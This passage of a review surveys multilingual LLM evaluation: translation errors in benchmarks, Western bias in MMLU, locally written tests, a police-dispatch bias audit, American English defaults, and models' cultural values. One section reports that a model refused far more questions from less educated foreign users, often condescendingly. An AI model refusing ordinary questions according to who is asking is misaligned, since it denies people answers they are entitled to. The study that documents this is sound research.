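Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how often models are tested on mistranslated questions and how much the errors lower their scores. They used machine translations of three English tests into European languages. GPT-5.2 marked the errors, and eight other models answered the questions. About 63% of the answers were to translated questions with at least one marked error. Models were 6.8 percentage points less likely to get these questions right, after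 adjusting for whether the same model had solved the English original. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss of about 4.3 points in the overall score.

This estimate is rough, because GPT-5.2's markings overlapped only moderately with those of professional translators (an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a sentence that is hard to translate may be hard to understand even in a good translation. But estimates based on three other AI annotators were similar, from 5.6 to 7.5 points per affected question. Thellmann and colleagues also found that the errors lowered every model's score by about the same amount, so removing the estimated effect left the ranking almost unchanged. A translated test can therefore be a good guide to which model is best in French even if it is a poor guide to how much worse that model is in French than in English.

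Bad translation can also raise a score. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes tests whose makers translated questions and answer options separately, so that grammatical gender gave away the answer. A feminine verb in the question, for instance, can rule out every masculine option. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, compared machine translations with versions that bilingual medical experts had corrected. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, yet on multiple-choice and logic questions their corrections changed scores by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, raising some scores and lowering others.

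A few questions have no good translation in some languages. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the languages use one verb for both. It also removed two questions about compass directions from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language with no words for north, south, east or west.

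### The gaps that remain

Most models still perform worse in other languages than in English when the questions are carefully translated. On the corrected questions in *HealMed*, 14 models scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. The average drop was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

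These averages combine very different models. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more text. Among the open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 had nearly the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but Gemma scored 9.7 points lower in the three languages and Qwen 26.8 points lower. All three models with specialist medical training still scored more than 13 points lower.

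For the leading models, much of the gap between languages quoted from older maths tests was an artefact, and the remaining gap is small in the languages that researchers usually test. MGSM now reveals little about this gap because the best models solve nearly every question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also argues that such translated tests mostly measure mathematical skill, which a model can have without writing the language well.

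### What a translated exam leaves out

Even a perfectly translated test keeps the content of the original. The best-known example is MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam that developers routinely translate to show how well their models handle other languages. Its 57 subjects include American history and law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators check 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The annotators labelled 86.5% of the cultural questions as Western, and nearly three quarters of those concerned the United States. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

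The share was 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science and maths. One section on moral judgement requires the model to apply American moral standards, so a model that applied Tanzanian ones in Swahili would lose marks. Translated school tests have the same problem. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, cites a science question about why Nevada gets so little rain.

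A translated exam can hide bias. If a model scores 85% in both English and Swahili on an exam about the American constitution, it can answer questions about that constitution equally well in both languages, but it may know nothing about Tanzania's constitution.

Singh and colleagues released a version of the exam in 42 languages, labelled the culture-dependent questions, and recommended reporting scores on them separately from scores on the rest. Separate scores help to show how much a result depends on Western knowledge, but labelling the existing questions doesn't add any about Tanzania. The ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on the culture-dependent questions (an average of 5.7 changes in rank) than on the others (3.4).

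### Tests written in each language

Hupkes and Bogoychev instead had native speakers write 500 questions per language from popular Wikipedia pages on local topics, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. They then had the non-English questions translated into English, and those originally written in English translated into the other 30 languages.

For some languages, a model's scores on the local and the translated questions differed by more than 20 points. The local score was higher in some languages and lower in others, so the average difference across all languages was close to zero for the best models. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that translated questions were good enough. Most models also did better on local questions in the local language than in English translation, by 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Translating everything into English first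 can therefore hurt performance as well as improve it.

Whether a translated exam can stand in for a local one depends on the subject. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models a translated MMLU and seven local tests in Nordic and Baltic languages. They predicted each model's local score from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding its translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The added score clearly helped for four of the tests, including Swedish university entrance and licensing exams and, more surprisingly, a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz. It helped less reliably for the Danish citizenship exam and didn't measurably help for questions about Swedish people and events. Those were the only questions without multiple-choice options, so their format may partly explain the result.

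The weakness of local tests is that their questions differ between languages. If a model gets 90% on the Korean questions and 70% on the Lingala ones, the Lingala questions may be harder. *Global PIQA* addresses this with two halves. One has 103 questions translated into 131 language varieties. The other has 100 questions for each of 136 varieties, written mostly by researchers who speak them. About 60% of the questions in this second half involve something local, such as a dish or a custom. Native speakers checked both halves.

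The commercial models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the strongest of the group averaged over 90% on each half. Google's Gemma 4, the best of the downloadable models, averaged 82.4% on the translated half, with 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. The table gives the best score any model achieved in each of five African languages.

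| | Translated questions (%) | Local questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |

Guessing would score 25% on the translated questions, which have four options, and 50% on the local ones, which have two. In Ekpeye, the best model barely beats guessing on questions about everyday objects. This is the plainest example of claim A, and correcting the translations is unlikely to change it.

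Models fail in a different way in Lingala and Malagasy. They understand the languages well enough to answer translated questions but do much worse on local ones. The 20-point drop in Lingala is even larger after allowing for guessing, with the score falling from about 89% to 44%. Some of the drop in each language is probably chance, because a score based on 100 questions can easily be off by several points and these two languages had the largest drops of all those tested. The local scores are also easy to overinterpret, since Isoko's 96% probably means that its questions were easy.

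### Whether models stereotype social groups

A model can be equally accurate in every language and still treat women differently from men. Researchers often test for this with pairs of inputs that differ only in social group, and they have done so mostly in English.

In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers, published up to the end of 2024, that tested for social bias in languages other than English or in several languages at once. They found 376 test sets in 67 languages, counting each language of a multilingual test as a separate set. Chinese had the most, with 30, followed by Spanish with 28 and French and German with 24 each. About 70% of the sets were in languages with plenty of data. Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, had none, and Swahili and Persian had fewer than five each.

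Many of these tests were adapted from American ones, and translating them causes more trouble than translating maths tests. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality because the American category didn't fit, while others added caste, which the American tests lacked. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so two English sentences that differ only in that pronoun become identical when translated. In French, changing a person's gender can change so many other words that the two sentences no longer make a clean comparison. Only 36% of the tests explicitly documented how their makers had handled such cultural questions.

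Gamboa and colleagues distinguish *representational* harm, such as repeating a stereotype, from *allocational* harm, or giving a group less of something, such as jobs or loans. All the studies in their review dealt with representational harm. A 2026 audit of emergency calls comes closer to allocational harm.

### The police dispatch audit

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of imaginary emergency calls. Each model had to assign one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that requires specialist responders). The 15 scenarios, five each for religion, gender and race, each had two versions. For religion and race, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black man, and the other had no such detail. For gender, one version had a woman in the role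 and the other a man. Each model answered each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with small changes to the opening and closing words, for a total of 19,800 answers.

Guey and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the average levels for the two versions. If a model gives a call an average level of 2.4 when a woman is being followed home and 2.0 when a man is, the difference is 0.4. They then averaged the absolute values of these differences across models and scenarios.

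| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The models showed about twice as much gender bias in Mandarin as in English, but about twice as much race bias in English as in Mandarin. Testing in only one language can therefore overstate or understate the bias in the other, and the results alone would not show which. Averaging all the bias scores for each language hides these differences because they nearly cancel, making the two languages look the same.

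The average difference of 0.1 is small on a five-level scale, but it varied sharply with the type of scenario. It was 0.015 for the six scenarios with violence in progress, where the models gave calls almost the same level whoever was involved, and 0.207 for the nine ambiguous ones, such as loitering or an abandoned bag.

The direction of the effect often contradicted the obvious stereotype. In English, describing the man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 on average. The priority was higher when the person followed home was a woman rather than a man, by 0.27 in English and 0.37 in Mandarin. Many people would defend giving women higher priority in this case, and the audit has no correct answers against which to judge it.

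The comparison between languages is less controlled than the comparison within each one. The translator moved the Mandarin calls to Chinese places and institutions, so the setting changed along with the language, and "a Black man" is a more unusual description in most Chinese cities than in American ones. Each category also has only five scenarios, so a single scenario can shift the result a lot. For example, a theft of underwear from a laundry room produced a clear gender difference in Mandarin and none in English.

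The audit gives little support to the idea that a model's country of origin determines its bias. Five of the 11 models were Chinese, but DeepSeek and Claude had the largest differences overall, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest. The models answered with a single word, so the results don't measure stereotypes in reasoning traces, which a later section covers.

### Bias against speakers and bias in their language

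The audit compared women with men among calls in Mandarin, and found that a person's gender made more difference there than in English. It didn't test whether models are biased against Mandarin speakers. To test that, a researcher would compare the same call in the two languages, with the same setting and people, and see whether the Mandarin version got a lower priority or got the wrong priority more often.

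Either bias can exist without the other. A dispatch system might misunderstand a third of all calls in Swahili, from men and women alike. A test of gender stereotypes in Swahili would show no bias, even though every Swahili speaker would be worse off. Another system might understand Swahili perfectly but rank calls about men below identical calls about women. If its overall accuracy in Swahili matched its accuracy in English, a parallel test that reported only overall accuracy would show no gap.

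## Bias against people who write English as a second language or in a non-American variety

Even an all-English corpus contains far more writing by some groups of English users than by others. A model trained on it could therefore work less well for second-language writers, or for native speakers in Lagos or Delhi, than for native speakers in Ohio.

### How American English becomes the default

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared American and British English across the stages of building a model. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British words and counted both forms in six pretraining corpora and 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference tuning. Most pairs differ only in spelling, like *color* and *colour*, while 275 are different words, like *elevator* and *lift*.

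American forms were more common in all the data. In the pretraining corpora, they made up 73% (Wikipedia) to 87% (a collection of books) of the spelling pairs, and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary pairs. In the tuning datasets, 76.2% of the 28.9 million uses of words on the list were American. The share was higher, at 80.9%, in data for preference tuning, reward models and safety.

Nayeem and Rafiei call American English overrepresented, meaning that it makes up more than half of what they counted. That is a strange standard, since the United States has about five times as many people as Britain. But comparing the two populations isn't right either, because schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions. The counts show that American English dominates the data, but not whether its share is disproportionately large.

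Tokenizers also slightly favour American forms. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.21 tokens for the American words in the vocabulary pairs and 2.57 for the British ones, or 16% more. For spelling pairs the difference is 4.5%. Few words in an ordinary British sentence are on the list, so the extra tokens for a British writer are trivial compared with those for someone writing in Odia. The tokenizer of StableLM 2, a British model, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does, because its developers built on an American tokenizer.

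To find out which forms the models themselves expect, Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except for one regional form, and kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. They tested the base and tuned versions of five models. All ten predicted the British sentences less well, and in all five cases the gap was larger in the tuned version. (Ryan and colleagues found that tuning can also widen the gaps between American, Indian and Nigerian English, which a later section covers.)

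Finally, they had ten models answer questions in about 50 words and used a program to label each answer American or British. The program compares how often the answer's phrases occur in American and British books. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of answers to a set of encyclopedia-style questions that the program labelled American.

| Model | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
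|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 74.7 | 47.3 |
| StableLM 2 (1.6B) | 74.0 | 69.7 |

The first column is good evidence of an American default, including in models from China and Britain. The second is harder to interpret because the program has to label every answer American or British, and many 50-word answers probably contain nothing distinctive of either. Although the program sorted 93% of news passages correctly, it would label some answers American even if a model followed the instruction perfectly.

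American spelling mostly irritates a British user, but it matters more to a Nigerian pupil whose teacher marks *color* wrong. None of these measurements tests whether people who write British or Nigerian English get worse answers.

### Prompts from native and non-native writers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people to test this in *Native Design Bias*. Each writer saw a task with a piece missing, along with the answer a model ought to give, and filled in the missing piece. If the answer was "4 stars", for instance, the writer wrote a product review that deserved four stars. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Claude 3 models (Haiku and Sonnet) and a small Qwen model.

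They compared *Western native* writers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as Britain, the United States or Australia, with native speakers from elsewhere and with non-native speakers. Five of the ten tasks had a right answer, such as choosing the sentence that completes a story. One asked for the star rating of a review, which is partly a matter of opinion, and four asked the model to write something, such as a news article from a summary. The table gives average accuracy on the first two kinds of task.

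| Writers | Tasks with a right answer (%) | Star ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Western native | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| Other native | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| Non-native | 85.2 | 80.4 |

On tasks with a right answer, Western native writers had a 1.4-point advantage over non-native writers and a 1.7-point advantage over other native speakers. The gap was clearest in the two OpenAI models and small or absent in the others. When predicting star ratings, the models did worst on reviews by Western native writers, by more than six points. When GPT-4o misjudged one of these reviews, it guessed too high about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other groups. Perhaps Western reviewers write more warmly about food they would give only three stars. On the writing tasks, a Llama model gave the results for each group similar grades.

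The gap of 1.4 points is small, and only two to five Western native writers worked on each set of examples, so one careless writer could have shifted the result. The study may also understate the problem for people who are still learning English. Of the 86 non-native writers, 72 rated their own English in the top two of the six levels on the European scale, and models were more accurate for writers with better English.

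### When the model knows who is writing

Reusens and colleagues also added an instruction to respond as if the user were a native speaker, or a non-native one, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. An earlier version of the study, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), gives the results for each model. On tasks with a right answer, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 87 to 88% when the instruction described the writer as native and 63% when it described the same writer as non-native. Whether the description was true made almost no difference. GPT-4o scored 93 or 94% in every case.

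Much of Sonnet's drop came from answering in the wrong language. It replied to 668 prompts in Spanish, regardless of the writer's first language. Haiku lost marks because it tended to explain why one option was better than another when the task called for only the option, and the scoring counted an answer that mentioned both options as wrong. Someone told to help a non-native speaker might reasonably add an explanation, so this part of the effect is weak evidence of how good the help was.

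In another test, the models first guessed from the prompt whether its writer was a native speaker and then did the task. This mostly lowered accuracy for both groups. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for native writers and from 93% to 84% for non-native ones. The gap between the groups grew noticeably only in GPT-3.5, from one percentage point to three.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), a study from MIT, found much larger effects. The researchers put short biographies before multiple-choice questions without changing the questions. One biography introduces Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who writes that he speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" Others describe an astrophysicist from Mumbai with shaky English, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. The researchers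 tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for the non-native writers than when given no biography. In February 2026, MIT News reported significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions. That overstates the results of the main experiment, in which GPT-4's drop on the science questions was not statistically significant.

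Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

| Biography | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more education | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more education | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
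| American, less education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Neither a foreign background nor little schooling alone changed Claude's score much, but together they lowered it by 26 points. Llama did badly with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the educated Iranian, so the extra text itself seems to have hurt its performance. This effect can look like prejudice when the baseline has no biography, so comparisons between biographies are more informative.

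Claude also refused less educated foreign users most often. It declined to answer 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no user biography, 3.8% for educated foreigners and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused. The researchers judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking.

Some of the quoted replies look more like confused role-play. Asked about inflation, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, so Claude may have read the biography as a character to play. Role-play doesn't explain the other replies, such as one in which Claude refused to answer because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

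People rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies are exaggerated. But chatbots with a memory feature store personal details and use them in later conversations, so a model may well have similar information about a user. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

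### Is a worse answer to an unclear prompt bias?

Suppose a German landlord asks a chatbot, "I will eventually sell my flat next year. Must I tell my tenant now?" The German word *eventuell* means "possibly", so he may mean only that he might sell. A model that reads this literally, as most native speakers would, will treat the sale as settled and may give him the wrong advice.

Suppose someone who writes English as a second language asks a model, "I have sell my flat last month. I must tell it to my tenant?" The grammar is poor but the meaning is obvious. If the model gives a worse answer to this than to a corrected version, the only reason is the user's English.

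The landlord gets a worse answer in both cases, so both count towards claim A. Calling the result unfair takes a further argument, which is easy to make in the second case because the model had all the information it needed. In the first case, it seems reasonable to ask whether a careful human reader would have done better with the same words. That reader might have asked whether the sale was certain. A reader who knew that the landlord spoke German might have guessed what he meant, so knowing a writer's background can improve an answer as well as make it worse.

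Most users of English are second-language speakers, so developers can't treat learners' mistakes as rare noise. If a model misunderstands a common mistake that it could have learned to understand from more examples in its training data, the developer is partly responsible.

The main example in *Native Design Bias* shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The model had to choose the best of three reasons why "We eat many people" makes no sense, and the intended answer was C. In a native writer's version, C was that eating humans would be cannibalism. In a non-native writer's version, B was "People can't be eaten" and C was "Eating people is a crime". GPT-4o got the non-native version wrong by choosing B. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, since B was a direct translation from the writer's first language and meant the same as one of the native writer's wrong options.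 But B is a sensible answer in plain English, and many native speakers would choose it. The two writers also gave different reasons, so the prompts differed in more than their English.

A controlled comparison would vary only the English. The question, the facts in it and the right answer would stay the same, and so would anything else the text reveals about the writer, such as nationality or schooling. The scoring would also have to ignore differences in format. None of these studies does all of this while measuring the quality of answers:

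- Reusens and colleagues fixed the task and the intended answer, but each writer chose what to say. Their test with true and false descriptions is better controlled, because the prompt stays the same, but it measures the effect of the description and not of the writer's English.
- Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the question identical, so missing information can't explain the worse answers. But the biographies in non-native English also have foreign names and places, and the closely matched pairs vary education instead of English.
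- Nayeem and Rafiei came closest to changing only the form of the language, but their sentence pairs measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers.

An accent can change how a question sounds without changing its words, so speech can also be used to separate form from content. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared speech models' answers to speakers with six accents of English. An AI judge most often picked the answers to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents as the worst, but no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English in the overall ranking. Accent mattered more in one model, LFM2-Audio, whose answers were most helpful to speakers with a southern British accent and least helpful to those with an Eastern European one.

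## Whether English training data gives models Western opinions and values

People usually argue that models answer with Western opinions and values because people in a few societies, above all the United States, write a disproportionate share of the English text that models learn from, and because models absorb the opinions in their training text. If both premises are true, a model's answers should lean towards the opinions of those societies.

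Researchers have mostly tested whether models express Western opinions, by comparing models' answers with people's. They have much less evidence on whether English training text comes mostly from Westerners and represents their views. American writing clearly makes up a large share of English corpora, since American spellings far outnumber British ones in all the data that Nayeem and Rafiei counted. But spelling doesn't show whether a writer lives in Ohio or Manila. People who write web pages are also not a random sample of any country's population, so a model that copied the average opinion in American web text might still disagree with the average American.

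### Giving a model an opinion survey

Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a model's answers with those of thousands of people in many countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. One question is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The researchers recorded the probability that a model from the AI company Anthropic gave to each option, then compared it with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option.

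Their measure of similarity is one minus the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, averaged over the questions. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the share of people who chose it, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all the options. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence and the distance are both 0 when p equals q for every option, and both 1 when no option has both p and q above 0.

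One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If we assume for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy, then for the United States m, the average of the model's and Americans' answers, is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The first sum is 0.267 and the second is 0.145, so the divergence is half their total, 0.206.

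| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "a strong economy" (%) | 41.2 | 83.1 |
| Divergence from the model | 0.206 | 0.603 |
| Distance (square root) | 0.454 | 0.776 |
| Similarity (1 − distance) | 0.546 | 0.224 |

The model's responses to this question are closer to Americans' than to Russians', but not very close to either. Two in five Americans gave an answer that the model almost ruled out.

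Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues thought this was probably because the model had learned mostly from English text and from English feedback given mainly by North Americans, but they did not test this by changing the training data.

A weakness of Jensen-Shannon distance is that it ignores the order of the options. Suppose a model always answers "agree strongly", everyone in one country answers "agree", and everyone in another answers "disagree strongly". The model's similarity to both countries is 0. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) explain in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that many researchers now prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. On a four-point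 scale, a similarity score based on it would be 0.67 for the first country and 0 for the second.

### The cultural map

Another common method places models on a map of the world's values, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The map uses ten survey questions, which, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and personal autonomy. Factor analysis condenses the answers into two scores, and a country's position is the average of its people's scores.

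The horizontal axis runs from *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which include tolerance and personal well-being. The vertical axis runs from *traditional* values, which give more weight to religion, family and authority, to *secular-rational* values.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave the ten questions to OpenAI's models and later added GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", or a similar phrase, and measured how far its answers were from those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). All five models were on the self-expression side of one axis, and they varied more on the other.

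The model's closeness to Finland and Andorra is odd if it simply copies the people who write most English text. Tao and colleagues suggest its lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, the mix of training text or the values of OpenAI's American developers, but their experiment couldn't separate these effects.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a given country brought its answers closer to the values of 71% of the countries and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model must have learned a good deal about Jordanian values, even though its default answers didn't reflect them. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

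Asking a model how someone from a particular country would answer can produce a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%. In the actual survey, about 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as among Americans.

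### Results from newer models

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 66 countries and territories, using a Wasserstein-based score where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

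A high score doesn't always mean that a model leans towards a country. If Chileans give answers close to the world average, any set of answers near that average will match theirs fairly well. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the answers of all the countries and measured how well that average matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the world average did. It matched some other rich countries better than the average did, but matched most countries, including Chile, worse. This looks more like a lean towards rich countries in general than towards the United States.

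*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer American advantage, but on a different measure. The researchers told five American and five Chinese models to play an average person from each of 20 countries. The models answered 24 questions by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as how important it is to have a boss you can respect. The answers to these questions score a society on six dimensions, including individualism. Whichever country the models were playing, their scores stayed close to the middle.

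Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' error, so that a country wouldn't score well just because it was close to the average. If a country is 20 points from the average and the models miss its true scores by 10, the ratio is 2. The United States had the highest ratio at 1.99, and Germany was second at 1.13. China had 0.87 and Bangladesh 0.59. So the models were unusually good at answering as Americans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they give American answers when nobody mentions a country.

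A country's ratio rose with its share of web content, as the training-text explanation predicts, but this is weak evidence. Sukiennik and colleagues estimated web content from each country's main language, which counts everything that British, Indian and Nigerian writers publish in English toward the United States' share. The United States is so far ahead of the other countries on both measures that it probably accounts for much of the correlation. The ratio also rose with national income.

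*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave Hofstede's questions to eight models without mentioning a country, and compared the results with those of six countries. Five models were closest to the United States: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two DeepSeek models. When told to answer as people from France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

On Hofstede's survey, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, whereas Tao and colleagues had placed GPT-4 nearest to Australia and farthest from Jordan on the cultural map. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Hofstede's survey has many questions about work, while the map relies on questions about religion and sexuality. But they suggest that a model doesn't have a single "culture" that every survey will detect.

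In these studies, Chinese models don't lean towards China. The DeepSeek models in Luther and Brown's study were farther from China than from any of the other five countries. In Sukiennik and colleagues' study, Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with 63 demographic groups from the three countries, and none favoured its home country. The Chinese model did worst of the three on the Chinese groups, but it was also much the smallest, with 4 billion parameters against 11 and 12 billion. These results are evidence against the idea that models simply reflect their developers' national values. They fit the training-text explanation better, since Chinese models are also trained on a great deal of English.

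### Asking in another language

Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish to test whether a model links each language with the opinions of its speakers. The model's answers did not become more like those of people in the countries where people speak these languages. Even in Russian, its answers were closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

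Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two years later. They asked models questions in eight languages and compared the answers with those of people in ten countries. In over 82% of 240 cases, the models' answers were closer to local people's when the questions were in the local language instead of English. The table gives the scores for two countries, averaged over all eight models and for GPT-5 alone.

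| Prompt | China, average | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, told to play a local | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, told to play a local | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, changing the language helped about as much as naming the country. For GPT-5, naming the country helped far more than changing the language, and doing both added almost nothing further. The 82% figure covers more than the effect of language, because in two thirds of the 240 cases the prompt had already told the model which country to imitate.

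The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues counted any rise in a country's score as a success, even though the rises were small. A model's match with China can rise by 0.025 while its answers remain closer to those of Americans. The studies also used different models and methods. Durmus and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, while Liu and colleagues showed each model five examples and asked it to write out percentages for the options. A model asked for percentages in Chinese may take this as a request to predict how Chinese people would answer, so its answers could shift without any change in its own opinion.

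Other results suggest that language is an unreliable way to steer opinions. Sukiennik and colleagues found that American models matched China better when prompted in Chinese and the United States better when prompted in English, while Chinese models did the opposite. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the prompt language shifted what models treated as neutral, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the topic.

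### Whether the surveys measure anything stable

A model's answer to a survey question can change when the wording changes, or even when the same prompt is repeated. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how much this affects results by repeating Tao and colleagues' cultural-map study with 12 models: six American, one European, four Chinese and one Saudi-Chinese (AceGPT). They used 30 versions of the instructions, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).

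With neutral instructions, all ten models that could be placed on the map were on the self-expression side. The table gives some of their positions. A higher first number means more self-expression, and a higher second number means more secular values.

| Model | Origin | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
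| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

Nguyen and Ahmad say that the models cluster near Western populations, but the cluster is very loose. Two versions of Qwen2.5 are more than four units apart on the vertical axis, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the earlier study.

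The individual positions were also unstable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is as large as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

To measure this instability, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated three standard deviations for each question: one for a model's answers to the same prompt when repeated, one for its answers to the 30 versions, and one for the differences between models. They added the first two and divided by the third. A result above 1 means that the model's own answers varied more than answers differed between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two.

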